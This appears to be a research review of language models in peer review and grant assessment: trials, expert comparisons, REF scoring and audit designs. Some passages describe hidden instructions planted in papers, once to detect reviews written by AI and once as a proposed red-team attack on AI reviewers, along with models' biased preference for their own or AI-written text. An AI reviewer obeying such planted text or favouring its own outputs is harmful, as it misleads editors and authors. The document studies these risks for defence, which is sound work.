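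The trial is much less informative about heavier use. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classed 48.2% of those under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those under limited use, a gap of 12.8 percentage points. Dividing the interval for the rule's overall effect on scores by 0.128 gives −0.52 to +0.55 points for the reviews whose wording changed enough to alter Pangram's label. These calculations are rough because they treat the gaps as exact and assume the rule affected scores only through the reviews being counted.

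The share of reviewers who let AI judge the paper for them may have differed even less. Suppose 15% did so under limited use and 5% under the ban, and that this raised the scores they gave by half a point. The average score would then be 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 points higher under limited use, which is within the trial's margin of error.

An unchanged average could also hide self-preference. If models led reviewers to raise scores for AI-written papers and lower them equally for human-written ones, the two effects could cancel out. Random assignment would make this easy to test by comparing the score gap between the two groups of reviewers on AI-written papers with the gap on human-written papers. The reported analysis does not separate the two kinds of paper.

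The results offer weak evidence about correlated errors. If limited use had made reviewers' mistakes more alike, averaging would have removed less of the error, and papers' average scores would have been more spread out. Their standard deviation was 0.72 under limited use and 0.74 under the ban. This is mildly reassuring about scores, but score compression would have reduced the spread and could have hidden an increase. The standard deviations also don't show whether reviewers raised the same criticisms.

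The ban was hard to enforce. The instructions hidden in papers flagged only 2.9% of reviews even under limited use, where reviewers were free to upload a paper. Nearly everyone surveyed under that rule had used a model, so the method evidently catches only a small part of such use. Some respondents wanted a complete ban because they expected limited use to expand, while others thought unenforceable restrictions punished only honest reviewers.

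### Claude against paid experts

Most comparisons use ordinary journal and conference reviews, which tired volunteers often write in a hurry. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, set a higher standard by using 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve a draft before they submit it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

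Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice. In the "matched" condition, it received the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it received a prompt written for reviewing and searched the web 12.4 times per review on average. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then judged pairs of reviews without being told which was human. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders of presentation.

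The tuned AI reviews won all 132 pairs in which GPT-5.5 reached a consistent verdict, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two pairs, the verdict depended on the order of the reviews. GPT-5.5 saw only the reviews in this test. When it also had the manuscript, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, according to Dolan's article for the news site PsyPost, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026).

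The ratings also favoured Claude. Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives averages of 8.7 out of ten for Claude and 6.0 for the experts. The gap was widest on sources (9.55 against 4.73) and on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95). Web search explains much of Claude's success on sources, since Claude won only 62% of pairs there without it. The experts scored low on figures partly because some of their reviews did not mention them. A reviewer who says nothing about a clear figure has not necessarily made a mistake, so these ratings may reflect thorough coverage more than good judgement.

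Three former journal editors, who had not read the manuscripts, each judged ten pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgements. With so few judgements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, so its 87% agreement with the editors just reflects how often they chose the AI review themselves (26 out of 30). Sina finds it telling that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often than with one another (80%), but two editors who each independently chose the AI review at that rate would agree 77% of the time. The agreement between editors is therefore little better than chance, and doesn't indicate that they were responding to the same merits in particular reviews.

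### Whether the checks rule out a preference for AI text

Using GPT-5.5 to judge Claude's reviews prevents a judge from favouring its own text, but it doesn't address models' shared preference for AI text, which earlier experiments suggest is the larger problem. To test for this preference, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style while keeping their arguments. If GPT-5.5 had been rewarding the style, the rewritten reviews should have scored higher. Their average fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87, and none of them beat the AI review.

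This is convincing evidence that wording does not explain a gap of almost three points. Length doesn't explain it either, since Claude also won all 44 pairs in which the reviews were about equally long. But the rewriting kept the human reviewers' choice of what to discuss, so it can't test whether GPT-5.5 favoured the points Claude chose. GPT-5.5 may have rated those points highly partly because it would have made them itself, since models raise the same criticisms as one another much more often than people do.

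King and Worthington also had Claude and GPT models swap roles as reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons. AI reviews beat the human ones more than 90% of the time whichever model was judging. The swap shows that the result does not depend on GPT-5.5, but two judges with the same preferences would also produce it. Testing whether the models favour their own reviews would require comparing how each judge rated Claude's reviews against GPT's, and the reported win rates only compare AI reviews with human ones.

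A separate check on accuracy depends less on taste. A model compared each claim in the matched AI reviews and the human reviews with the manuscript, and counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. For example, one human reviewer had complained that robustness checks were missing when they were in section 5.

| | Human reviews | Claude without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claims judged wrong | 152 of 956 (15.9%) | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) |
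| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

People rechecked 90 of these verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked Claude's claims as errors. The model also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers planted to test it. Claude therefore seems to have described the manuscripts more accurately than the experts did, but the check does not measure whether its claims were important.

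The editors' judgements are the best evidence on whether people share GPT-5.5's preference, but they judged criticisms of papers they hadn't read. Li objects that they therefore could not assess a review's scientific depth. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have specialised in the papers' subjects, and that a language model drew up the aspects on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. Erz still considers the study careful in many respects and believes that models are excellent reviewers.

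Specialists who know a paper well might be harder to impress. In the expert study of *Nature*-family papers, they rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's. The study used an older model and a different measure, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, GPT-5.2's clear but modest lead is a reason to doubt that a win rate near 100% would hold if specialists did the judging.

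Neither the ratings nor the accuracy check tests whether Claude favours manuscripts that a model wrote. The study also compares one AI review with one human review, so it can't show what a second AI review would add. King and Worthington say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing, or whether the reviews led to better papers. The role-swapping test would be a good place to start, because it compared several AI reviews with a human one, and researchers could count how many criticisms the AI reviews shared.

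The most reasonable conclusion is that a strong model can give authors better feedback on a draft than a well-paid expert, at least in the fields that use rapidPeer. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, interprets the result similarly and would leave publication decisions to an accountable editor.

One of King and Worthington's proposals goes further. A journal would publish an official prompt, and authors would submit the resulting AI review with their paper and a letter about any remaining disagreements. Authors could then revise a paper until the official prompt produced a favourable review, which would encourage the kind of tailoring described in the previous section. A second AI review from a private prompt, also sent to the editor, would make tailoring harder but not impossible, since both reviews could come from models with similar preferences. The AAAI organisers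 kept their exact prompts secret to prevent such tailoring.

### Comparisons at journals

Two 2026 studies of journal manuscripts, which King and Worthington summarise, seem to disagree. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews were AI-generated. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

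The studies used different models, instructions and manuscripts, which may be enough to explain why their findings disagree. But they also measured different things, so both findings could be correct. An editor may reasonably rate a clear, well-organised AI review above a human one, even if a set of human reviews raises a wider range of points. A journal that relied on ratings of single reviews could therefore replace all its reviewers with one model and see its quality scores rise, without detecting the loss of variety.

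Ratings also depend on who gives them. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, and concludes that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews. The AAAI survey is a large exception. Authors there preferred the AI reviews on most criteria, and more strongly than committee members did. Li points out that AAAI authors did not have to answer every comment. This may have made it easier for them to appreciate a long list of suggestions.

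AI reviewers that write useful comments may still make poor decisions. Shen (2026), in *JMIR AI*, found that open-source models showed little bias towards authors' affiliations but were too inaccurate in their editorial decisions to replace human reviewers. The AAAI and Harvard studies asked their AI reviewers only for comments, so their favourable results do not contradict Shen's.

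## Grant panels and national research assessment

Grant reviewers have to forecast how well research will go, whereas manuscript reviewers judge finished work. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) point out that even the eventual results can't show which reviewers forecast well. A sensible idea for a vaccine, for example, may fail because of unexpected side effects. UK funders usually ask several specialists to score each proposal, and a panel of other experts then ranks the shortlist. The panel often has to compare proposals on unrelated subjects, and the highest-ranked ones get the money.

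National research assessment judges past work, but on a much larger scale. The UK ran its Research Excellence Framework (REF) in 2014 and 2021, and the next one will finish in 2029. According to REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), expert panels in 34 subjects will grade each university's research on a scale of one to four stars. Published work and other outputs count for 55% of the result, impact outside academia for 25%, and research strategy and environment for 20%. The results guide the distribution of about £2 billion a year.

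### Scoring published articles

Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and co-authors have tested whether ChatGPT can reproduce the judgements of the 2021 panels. The panels' scores for individual articles are not public, so the researchers used each department's average instead. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) sampled 200 articles in each of the 34 subjects, half from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest, and correlated ChatGPT's score for each article with its department's average.

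Using a department's quality as a substitute for an article's lowers the correlation with a model's scores, because good departments publish some weak articles, while sampling only the extremes raises it. A model could also achieve a high correlation by recognising what strong departments have in common, such as expensive methods or fashionable topics, even if it couldn't tell a department's best article from its worst. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) treats a higher correlation as a sign of better article scores only "in the absence of bias", and these data can't show that bias is absent.

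Sandström and Thelwall (2026) report in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that the correlations for articles range from weak to moderate and are stronger in the health, life and physical sciences. Clinical medicine was an exception, with a negative correlation. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) suggests that the articles may have come from too few departments, since ChatGPT's scores in medicine did rise with citations.

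Correlations were higher for the statements in which departments describe their research environment. Here the researchers could compare ChatGPT's score with the panel's actual environment score. These are some of the rank correlations in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025):

| Subject | Correlation with panel scores |
|---|---|
| Sociology | 0.79 |
| Psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience | 0.78 |
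| Theology and religious studies | 0.76 |
| Engineering | 0.76 |
| Archaeology | 0.76 |
| Clinical medicine | 0.30 (not significant) |

Classics also showed no significant relationship. The high figures may partly reflect ChatGPT scoring reputation, because an environment statement contains many clues about which university wrote it and the 2021 results were already public.

Asking a model to score an article many times and averaging the results helps. If the model gives a score of 4 four times and 5 once, the average of 4.2 contains information that a single score would lose. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* used single scores and estimates that averaging thirty could have doubled its correlations. But thirty scores from one model are not equivalent to scores from thirty reviewers, because they share the model's consistent mistakes.

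Surprisingly, ChatGPT's scores agree better with expert judgement when it is given only the title and abstract than when it is given the full text, according to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025). An abstract doesn't contain enough to evaluate a study, so Sandström and Thelwall call such scores guesses, perhaps based on topics and methods that experts in a field tend to value. These guesses can be useful for predicting the average grade of a large department, but they are a poor basis for grading one article, and authors could influence them by rewriting a 200-word abstract.

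### Scoring grant proposals

Thelwall and colleagues obtained 2,267 proposals submitted in 2023 to two UK research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. Confidentiality rules required the models to run on a sealed computer system, so the researchers used six small or medium-sized open models. The models read only the sections of each proposal on the project's vision and approach. The best one, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored every proposal ten times with differently worded prompts.

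The table shows average rank correlations across the four funding calls. Reviewers scored proposals first, and panellists then scored the shortlisted ones.

| Scores compared | Reviewers | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma and one person | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Gemma and the average person's score | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Gemma did nearly as well as a reviewer but much worse than a panellist. The comparison with panellists is unfair, though, because they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, and Gemma had not. Part of the panellists' agreement therefore came from reading the same reports.

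How useful would Gemma be as an extra reviewer? Suppose that scores agree only because they all reflect a proposal's quality:

one reviewer's correlation with quality = √0.242 = 0.49

Gemma's correlation with quality = 0.186 / 0.49 = 0.38

On the same assumption, the average of two reviewers correlates 0.62 with quality. Adding Gemma, with its scores rescaled to match theirs, raises this to 0.66, while adding a third person instead raises it to 0.70. The model is therefore worth about half a reviewer, which is decent for something so cheap. But on its own, given two proposals, Gemma would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score only 57% to 61% of the time.

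A larger model that read the whole application would probably do better, though more text doesn't always help. Sandström and Thelwall tested several models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma's scores correlated with expert scores at 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries, but at 0.24 when it read the full proposals.

Other results vary widely. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of proposals to use a physics facility, in which AI scores correlated with expert scores at between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the year and the tool. They also cite *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), in which Thorne and colleagues had models comment on six proposals. Some of the suggestions were useful, but the comments were not good enough to replace human reviewers.

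### What funders do and allow

The la Caixa Foundation in Spain already uses language models to screen proposals. As Sandström and Thelwall describe it, the lowest-scoring proposals go to two experts for a quick review. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also consider it weak. All other proposals get three detailed reviews. This has slightly reduced the number of reviews needed.

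The human check protects applicants well if the experts judge independently. If two experts would each wrongly reject a good proposal 20% of the time, both would reject only 4% of the good proposals that the model flagged (0.2 × 0.2). More would be rejected if the experts deferred to the model's verdict or shared its biases.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, is being more cautious. As part of changes that began in October 2026, it plans a trial comparing AI judgements of past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI says human judgement will remain central. The trial will measure how closely AI judgements match those of past panels, which is only a weak test of accuracy.

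The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) forbids reviewers to use AI to analyse or critique applications. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* gives confidentiality as a reason, because reviewers can't know where a tool sends or stores the data. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeats the ban but allows applicants limited help from AI. Since September 2025, NIH has not considered applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' original ideas, according to Emory University's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*.

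Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, requires applicants to declare their use of generative AI, with some exceptions. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* prohibits reviewers from putting confidential applications into such tools. A sealed system like the one in the UK study could resolve the confidentiality problem. It wouldn't address a second concern, raised in Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, whose signatories say they value their reviewers' "unique perspectives".

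The REF 2029 guidance describes the exercise as a process of expert review. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, a summary written for the consultancy Research Consulting, says that the assessment process will use AI only for internal administration. AI is also unlikely to have a larger role in the following exercise without prior testing. Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the funding bodies that run the REF, told Times Higher Education that the REF was "not the place to experiment" because so much money is at stake (*REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*, 2026).

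Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* reports on a survey of almost 400 academics and other university staff. Three-quarters strongly disagreed with panels using AI to assess research outputs, and two-thirds strongly disagreed with universities using it to support their internal assessments.

Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment* describes a report led by the University of Bristol, which found that some universities were already using generative AI to assess research quality. Universities choose which outputs to submit to the REF, so if many of them relied on the same model, it could filter the country's research before any panel had read it. The REF's rules for panels would not prevent this.

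### AI-polished proposals

An AI reviewer that prefers AI text would favour applicants who had a model polish their proposals. If every applicant did this, the ranking would hardly change. The preference would distort the ranking most when only some applicants used a model. Funders' strict limits on AI help could make this worse, because applicants who obeyed them could score lower than those who ignored them.

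Score compression makes even a small preference matter. In one of the engineering calls, the human reviewers' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.82 points, while Gemma's had one of 0.29. If an average proposal gained 0.15 points for its polished prose and no competitor did, it would rise from the 50th percentile to about the 57th with the reviewers' spread of scores, but to the 70th with Gemma's. Rescaling the model's scores to match the human spread wouldn't help, because it would increase the gain in the same proportion.

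In the REF, averaging over a department's outputs would reduce a model's random error but not its preference for AI-polished text. Suppose the random error is 0.5 stars per output, and the model overrates polished text by 0.1 stars. Over 400 outputs, the random error in the department's average shrinks to 0.5/√400 = 0.025 stars. But if 80% of one department's outputs are polished and 30% of another's, the first gains 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05 stars over the second, however many outputs they submit. REF 2029 will cover work published from 2021 to 2028, so some of it predates ChatGPT, and researchers will have used a chatbot to write or edit much of the rest.

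These figures are hypothetical because the REF and grant studies described here did not measure self-preference or a preference for AI text. The REF 2021 articles appeared between 2014 and 2020, and the Swedish proposals are from 1994, so none contain chatbot prose. The UK proposals from 2023 may contain some, but Thelwall and colleagues did not compare AI-assisted proposals with others.

The Swedish data could support a rough test of self-preference. Some applicants wrote their proposals in English, and Gemma translated those written in Swedish before it and the other models scored them. If Gemma favoured its own wording, it should have rated the translated proposals higher, relative to the English ones, than the other models did.

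### One model for every field

The Swedish study also hints at homogenised judgement. The models' scores correlated at 0.34 with one another on average, but at only 0.22 with the experts' average scores. Sandström and Thelwall's figures imply that the experts' scores correlated at about 0.59 with one another. If models and experts agree only because both sets of scores reflect quality, quality accounts for at most 0.22²/0.59 = 0.08 of the 0.34. On that assumption, most of the agreement among the models came from something the experts did not reward.

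That could reflect a shared bias or real merit in the written project. The experts also graded applicants' competence, while the models saw no personal information. The models were less alike than the experts overall, so this isn't evidence that a mixed panel of models would be unusually uniform. Neither grant study measured how much the models' errors overlap or whether the models raise the same criticisms of a proposal.

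A country that used one model for everything would have no such variety. The REF is already moving towards a common standard. REF 2029 (2026) announced in November that its four main panels had agreed shared criteria and quality definitions for the first time. But people in each subject will still interpret these, and Roberts notes that panels differ in practice. Some science panels will consult citation counts, for example, while arts and humanities panels won't.

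Correlations within subjects can't show whether a model treats subjects fairly. If it took half a star off every history article, its ranking of those articles would stay the same, but history departments would look worse than they are. Funders could adjust the scores by subject, but they would need human grades to know how much to add. This wouldn't protect a minority approach within a subject, such as qualitative work in a mostly quantitative field. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that human panels can correct for such imbalances by considering the health of a field as a whole. They add that people may respond better than models to a new problem, such as an emerging virus, and that commercial models could bring their developers' political priorities into decisions about sensitive research.

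Algorithmic monoculture would be harder to escape here than in publishing, because a rejected manuscript can go to another journal while a university has only one REF. Thelwall and colleagues tentatively suggest using a model where funders now draw lots among good proposals, which raises a similar problem. The model would choose slightly better than chance on average. But a good proposal with a 50% chance in each draw would have an 87.5% chance of winning at least one of three (1 − 0.5³), whereas a model that undervalued its topic could reject it all three times.

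Relying on a model could also make its mistakes harder to find. Wonkhe's *Before we automate REF there are three issues* argues that panellists already take shortcuts under time pressure, and that AI could lead them to read even less of the work in their disciplines closely. By the 2030s or 2040s, there might be too few people expert enough to check its assessments. This is speculation, but a funder that planned to keep people in charge would need to make sure they still read enough research to disagree with the model.

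## What an audit should test before an AI reviewer is relied on

A conference, journal or funder can test for most of these problems before an AI review influences any decision. It has to test the system it will use, because results for one model are a poor guide to another. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges moved their own answers up by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. The prompt, the tools and the way the venue turns the output into a score can also change the result.

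### Deciding what the AI reviewer will do

The tests a venue needs depend on what it wants the AI reviewer for.

| Use | What a mistake does | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice to authors | Wastes the authors' time | How many objections are false |
| Error checking | Misses a flaw or casts doubt on sound work | Detection of planted errors, and false alarms on unaltered papers |
| Advice to area chairs | Sways the people who decide | The tests above, self-preference, variety of criticisms, and a live trial |
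| Scoring | Changes decisions directly | All of these, plus stability across repeat reviews and model versions |

In January 2026, ICML limited a Google AI tool to private advice. The tool gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline, and reviewers and area chairs never saw that feedback. Baumann and colleagues think AI may suit tasks whose results people can quickly verify, such as finding invented references. Leysen and colleagues would also have AI reviewers check claims, but would leave people to judge novelty and importance.

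The venue should write down how it intends to use the AI reviewer and keep to that use. An "error check" sent to an area chair that ends with a recommendation to reject is advice on the decision and needs the stricter tests.

### A crossed test for self-preference

Suppose a conference wants model A to advise its area chairs. The auditors start with papers written entirely by people and have several models rewrite each one without changing its claims. These models should include A, another model from A's company, and models from other companies. Several models, including at least one that did none of the rewriting, should then review every version.

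Suitable human-written originals are hard to find. Many recent papers contain AI text, and models may have been trained on older papers and people's opinions of them. Unpublished submissions from before ChatGPT would avoid both problems, if their authors agreed to their use.

Two people compare each rewrite with its original and discard it if a claim, number or citation has changed. Experts then score the versions without knowing who or what wrote them, and each expert sees only one version of a paper. The prompts for the AI reviewers must not name an author or a writing model, because Chae and colleagues found that a label alone changes scores. The audit should also remove AI-use statements. In an experiment by Leysen and colleagues, the decision model Jev's probability-weighted rating fell by 0.73 points when such a statement named ChatGPT as the research agent, and by 0.32 when it named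 Claude.

These invented averages show how to read the results. Model C is an outside model that wrote none of the versions.

| Scored by | Human original | A's rewrite | B's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Model C | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Experts | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Subtracting within a row removes each reviewer's leniency. The two preferences then come from different contrasts:

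A's preference for AI text = (5.4 − 5.0) − (5.3 − 5.2) = 0.3

A's own-model premium = (5.8 − 5.4) − (6.5 − 6.4) = 0.3

The first contrast uses B's rewrite, so A's preference for its own text can't affect it. It also subtracts the improvement that the experts saw. A real audit would average over several writing models in case A particularly favours B's text. The second contrast compares two AI texts, which cancels any preference for AI text in general, and subtracts the difference between them as judged by an outside model.

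If an author had A rewrite the paper, A would score it 0.8 points higher, but the experts' scores would justify only 0.1 of that gain. Of the other 0.7, 0.3 comes from the preference for AI text, 0.3 from the own-model premium, and 0.1 from a preference for A's version that C also shows but the experts don't.

If C came from A's company, it might share A's bias, and the test would then understate the premium. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, had a similar problem. One of its three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked another OpenAI model second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. The researchers could not tell whether Sol had favoured a related model or judged quality differently. They recommend using a neutral judge's ranking where it differs from the pooled one.

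An audit should compare versions of the same paper, because comparing different papers can create a false impression of bias, as it did in the conference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

### How many papers the test needs

The number of papers depends on the smallest effect the venue wants to detect and on how much the difference in scores varies from paper to paper. For a paired comparison:

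papers needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The number of papers an audit needs is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect size)². The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With a standard deviation of 1.0, detecting an effect of 0.2 points requires 7.84 × 25 = 196 papers, and detecting 0.1 points requires 784.

A standard deviation of 1.0 is realistic for human scores on a short scale. In the ICML trial, Kim and colleagues compared reviewers under two rules on 940 papers, and their margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.08 on the six-point scale. Scores on a ten-point scale vary more, and with the standard deviation of 1.74 calculated earlier from the NeurIPS 2014 data, the audit would need about 590 papers.

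Both contrasts in the example subtract one difference from another. If the two differences vary independently, their variances add up to 1.0² + 1.0² = 2.0, and the audit needs twice as many papers:

7.84 × 2.0 / 0.2² = 392

The audit needs fewer papers if the two differences tend to rise and fall together, which is likely when both reviewers read the same versions. With a correlation of 0.5, the number falls back to 196. Measuring the two differences on separate papers would take 392 papers for each, or 784 in total. If the contrast were also only 0.1 points, the total would be 3,136, or 16 times the original 196. This is the rule in the title of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

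To find out whether model A is more biased than model C, an auditor has to test the difference between them directly. Showing that A significantly favours rewritten papers and C does not is not enough, because A's result could be just above the threshold for significance and C's just below it. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against this inference because it lets studies that are too small appear to work.

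The experts' scores also have a margin of error, which is ±0.14 points with 196 papers and a standard deviation of 1.0. Finding no significant difference between originals and rewrites would therefore not show that their quality was equal.

Expert time is the main expense. Getting one expert score for each of three versions of 392 papers would take 1,176 readings. Having four models review six versions of each paper twice would take 18,816 reviews, which would cost about $1,100 at the average of 5.8 cents per review that Leysen and colleagues paid. Stronger models writing long reviews would cost more.

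Testing one model on more papers makes the result for that model more precise but reveals little about AI reviewers in general. Żatuchin's calculations suggest that testing more models is a better way to learn about AI reviewers in general than collecting more scores from the same ones.

### Comparing human, mixed and all-AI panels

A test for homogenised judgement has to cover whole panels, because a reviewer that seems excellent on its own may add nothing to three others. If the venue collects four human and four AI reviews of each paper, it can form one all-human panel, one all-AI panel and 16 panels of three people and one AI reviewer without collecting more reviews. If the venue plans to use a single model, the four AI reviews should include repeat runs of that model, since using models from four different companies would overstate the variety among the AI reviews.

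The main outcome is the number of distinct valid problems a panel finds. The auditors first put all the criticisms into a common format, so that experts can't easily tell which came from a model. The experts then reject the false criticisms and rate the importance of the rest. Duplicates count once. Reviewers should have the same limit on the number of criticisms, or longer lists will have an unfair advantage.

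This is slow work. In Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, each rating took about seven minutes on average, including the time to read the paper. At that pace, and with lists of the same length, 100 papers with eight reviews each would take about 630 hours.

Kim and colleagues suggest that models could take over such ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the scientists' verdicts on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, while two scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. But about 89% of the criticisms were correct, so a judge that approved every one would have scored slightly higher than the model. The model's score therefore doesn't show that it can recognise a false criticism. A venue that wants to use the model for these ratings should first test it on a set that includes criticisms known to be false.

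An audit can plant errors in papers to test whether reviewers miss the same problems. If four independent reviewers each find half of the errors, the panel as a whole will miss about 6% (0.5⁴). A panel that misses 25% gives much less protection than its size suggests. Some errors are harder to find than others, which raises the share that any panel misses, so the venue needs to compare human and AI reviewers on the same errors.

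An audit should separately test how AI reviewers treat unconventional work. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier findings that models put technical soundness ahead of novelty and may penalise innovative papers. Li and colleagues also concluded, on thin evidence, that AI reviewers undervalue critical human work. Experts could select papers with negative results, criticisms of a popular method, or approaches rare in their field, and pair each with a conventional paper of similar quality. The audit would then check whether a panel scores the unconventional papers lower. Famous papers that reviewers once rejected would make a poor test, because the models have probably learned that these papers are famous.

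Experts also tend to favour the approaches that are fashionable in their field, so some of the people choosing the pairs should work with the unconventional approach. The audit also needs to compare the AI reviewer with the all-human panels, because an AI reviewer that undervalues unusual papers by 0.2 points might still be an improvement if people undervalue them by 0.5.

### Why matching past decisions is a poor target

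Testing an AI reviewer against a conference's past decisions would take much less work, but a reviewer with no judgement at all can still score well on that test. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees agreed on 77.0% of the papers they both reviewed, while a reviewer that rejected everything would have matched either committee on about 77.3%.

Alharbi found something similar with an AI editor that read a paper and two AI reviews of it. Its decisions matched ICLR's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average AI score of at least 6. The AI reviewers' scores averaged 7 or more for every group of papers, including the clear rejections, so that rule must have accepted nearly every paper.

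Better measures, such as the chance of scoring an accepted paper above a rejected one, avoid this problem but still count the committee's decisions as correct. A reviewer would score lower for noticing a serious flaw that the committee missed, and higher for having learned the committee's prejudices.

Training a model on past reviews also doesn't guarantee that it can find errors. Zubeldia and colleagues tested a small open model trained on about 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews. It found less than 3% of the planted errors, even in machine learning, the field it was trained on. Larger models might learn more from the same reviews, but a venue should still test error detection separately.

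A decision can also be right for reasons unrelated to the review. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models summarise papers, criticise them, suggest improvements and decide whether to accept them. The models' decisions did not consistently follow from their own criticisms. Predictions were generally more accurate when based on human reviews than on the models' own, perhaps partly because human reviewers' wording hints at their verdict.

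Yuan and colleagues also edited the models' reviews to see whether the decisions changed. An auditor could similarly remove a review's most serious criticism and ask the model for its recommendation again. If the recommendation never changes, area chairs shouldn't treat the review as an explanation of it.

### Errors, rewriting, repeat reviews and new versions

An audit can test whether an AI reviewer detects planted errors by adapting Zubeldia and colleagues' design. They made three altered copies of each paper and planted four types of error. Each type normally appeared in all three copies, subtle in one, clear in another and blatant in the third. They also used papers newer than the models' training data. A venue should add errors of omission, such as a missing control, because these were especially hard to detect in earlier tests.

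The venue also has better material for an audit than outside researchers do. Alharbi found that the public PDFs of accepted ICLR 2026 papers were the final versions, not the ones reviewers had seen, and recovered only 16 of the earlier versions from the Internet Archive, whereas the conference has all of them.

Baumann and colleagues also want evidence that an error checker is accurate, and they want its false-positive rate to be acceptable. They say current systems have false-positive rates as high as 35%, which they consider too high for influencing reviewers, although authors might still find the systems useful.

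They also propose having people try to manipulate the AI reviewer before it goes into use. The attackers should hide instructions in papers, substitute words, and have a model rewrite each paper in response to its AI review. The attackers should know the reviewer's prompt, because authors may eventually obtain it. For rewritten papers, the audit would compare how much the AI reviewer's scores rose with how much the experts' scores rose, so that authors don't lose credit for writing more clearly.

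Repeat reviews measure how much an AI reviewer's ratings vary when the paper hasn't changed. In the experiment by Leysen and colleagues, Jev and Claude Sonnet 5.5, when asked only for a rating, gave the same paper two different ratings about 5% of the time. The other models and settings did so 10% to 38% of the time. A venue that uses scores should count how many papers cross the acceptance threshold on a second review. It also needs a plan for papers the system fails to review. Google's safety filter blocked all of Gemini 4 Argon's reviews of three papers because of an image in each PDF, although two other Gemini models reviewed the same papers without difficulty.

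A new model version can be worse than the old one. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their expert study, Gemini 3.0 Pro raised 37.7% of the good human criticisms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro raised only 13.9%. GPT-5.4 raised fewer than GPT-5.2 (26.6% compared with 32.3%), but more of its own criticisms were good.

The venue should therefore keep a private set of test papers and retest the AI reviewer on them whenever the model or prompt changes. It should also use one version for a whole round of reviewing. A company may withdraw its model version halfway through a round, but a venue that runs an open model itself can keep using the same version.

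### A randomised live trial

Offline tests can't show how reviewers and area chairs will react to an AI review. An experiment NeurIPS designed for its 2026 conference partly addresses this. For each paper, the conference randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone, use a language model freely, or use one with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition applied. Authors and reviewers must consent, so the results may not hold for people who decline. The conference also records every exchange with the model, which would let researchers trace criticisms back to it.

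Baumann and colleagues describe a more cautious trial that EMNLP, a language-technology conference, is running in 2026. Authors who submit papers see an AI review only after they have replied to the human reviewers, and then rate its accuracy and relevance. The AI review has no role in the decision. This is a good way to test AI reviews as advice to authors, but it can't measure their effect on area chairs.

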